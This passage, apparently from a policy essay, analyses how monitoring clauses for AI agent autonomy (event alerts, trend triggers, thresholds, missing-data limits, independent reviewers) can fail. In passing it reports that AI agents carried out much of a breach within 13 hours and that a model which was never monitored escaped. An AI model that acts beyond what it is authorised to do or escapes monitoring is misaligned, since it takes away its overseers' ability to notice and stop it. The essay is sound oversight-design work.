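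Event alerts and trend triggers can't replace each other. An event alert is meant to catch a particular agent doing something unauthorised, so that a person can stop it within minutes. A trend trigger is meant to detect that ordinary use has moved away from what the developer tested. According to Metz and Stone, OpenAI's agents did much of the work of the breach within 13 hours, so a rule that waits 14 days would have fired too late. But if thousands of users gradually let a coding agent run for twice as long, every session may be authorised and harmless, in which case an event monitor would not raise an alert. When a trend trigger fires because runs have become longer, the reviewer should check that the event monitor still works on them.

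### How clauses fail

Developers can raise a threshold as they approach it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. A rewrite at that point may be an improvement, and OpenAI was also strengthening its monitoring, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer is improving a threshold or avoiding it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, has warned that many of them are quietly walking back safety commitments, KQED reports.

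The model clause lets a developer raise its threshold after testing longer runs, because a ban on raising thresholds would go too far. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, likewise propose capability limits that can change as confidence in safety techniques grows. The 90-day delay prevents a developer from raising the threshold to avoid a trigger that is already close to firing. The drawback is that a faulty trigger also stays in force for 90 days. Even if it fired every week and each check took two days, the checks would take 26 working days of an analyst's time.

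Ensuring that a review has consequences is harder, as OpenAI's experience with the signals in May and June suggests. The default hold on expansion gives the developer a reason to finish the review. But if the owner is only late, the hold can delay a harmless feature and cost far more than the review. It also gives a hurried owner a reason to record "no change" on the last day. The clause requires a written cause and evidence so that this is harder to do, and an auditor could reopen a sample of closed alarms each year. The audit would add perhaps a few weeks of work, but without it the written reasons may become a formality.

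Missing data can make a system look safer than it is. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped, so a count of alerts from that model would have been zero. Gaps in usage data can also hide a problem. If the auto-approve share is 20% among recorded sessions but 10% of all sessions are missing, the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 28%, and the developer in the example has tested its safeguards only up to 25%. With 5% missing, the highest possible share is 24%, which is why the clause sets its limit on missing data at 5%.

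Run length needs more care, because only one turn in 1,000 lies above the 99.9th percentile. If the logging software fails on very long turns, losing 0.1% of the data could remove all the turns above that threshold. The clause therefore requires the developer to count turns with no recorded end. Under these rules, crashes and outages will cause some alarms unrelated to autonomy. Better coverage also takes resources. OpenAI's new token-level monitoring, which examines a model's output piece by piece, adds about 20% to the computing power its most capable training runs need. Logging when a turn starts and stops should take far less.

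An owner who gains from inaction may follow every step and still judge every rise harmless. Assigning the review to someone without growth targets removes the most direct incentive, but that person will know less about the product and will depend on its managers for explanations. The owner also needs the right to obtain data without the managers' consent. An employee whose shares gain value as the company grows still has some interest in the outcome, so independence inside a company is only partial. A review by outsiders would be more independent, but slower and harder to reconcile with users' privacy.

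The job named in the clause can also disappear. OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated news summary that does not represent the organisation's views. People who inherit such duties may handle them well, but an unresolved alarm can easily get lost in the transfer. Naming a successor in the clause reduces that risk and takes almost no effort.

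All of these remedies make a clause harder to change, which also makes a poor metric harder to replace. Run length, for example, could become a poor metric if models got faster. If a new model worked 2.5 times as fast, a job that used to take 45 minutes would take 18, and the 37.5-minute trigger would not fire until people delegated jobs that once took 94 minutes. The clause would still be in force, but reviewers would learn almost nothing from it. Staff might also focus on keeping one published number low while autonomy grew in ways it doesn't measure.

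It is best to make the procedure harder to change than the metric. Under the model clause, the owner, the deadlines and the default stay the same when an indicator changes, and every indicator expires after a year unless the committee renews it. The old trigger applies until its replacement works, so one is always in force while people argue about the new metric. This requires running two sets of code for several weeks and keeping enough data to compare them. The yearly expiry also gives people who dislike the trigger a regular chance to weaken it, which is a real drawback, but a smaller one than relying indefinitely on a number that no longer tracks autonomy.
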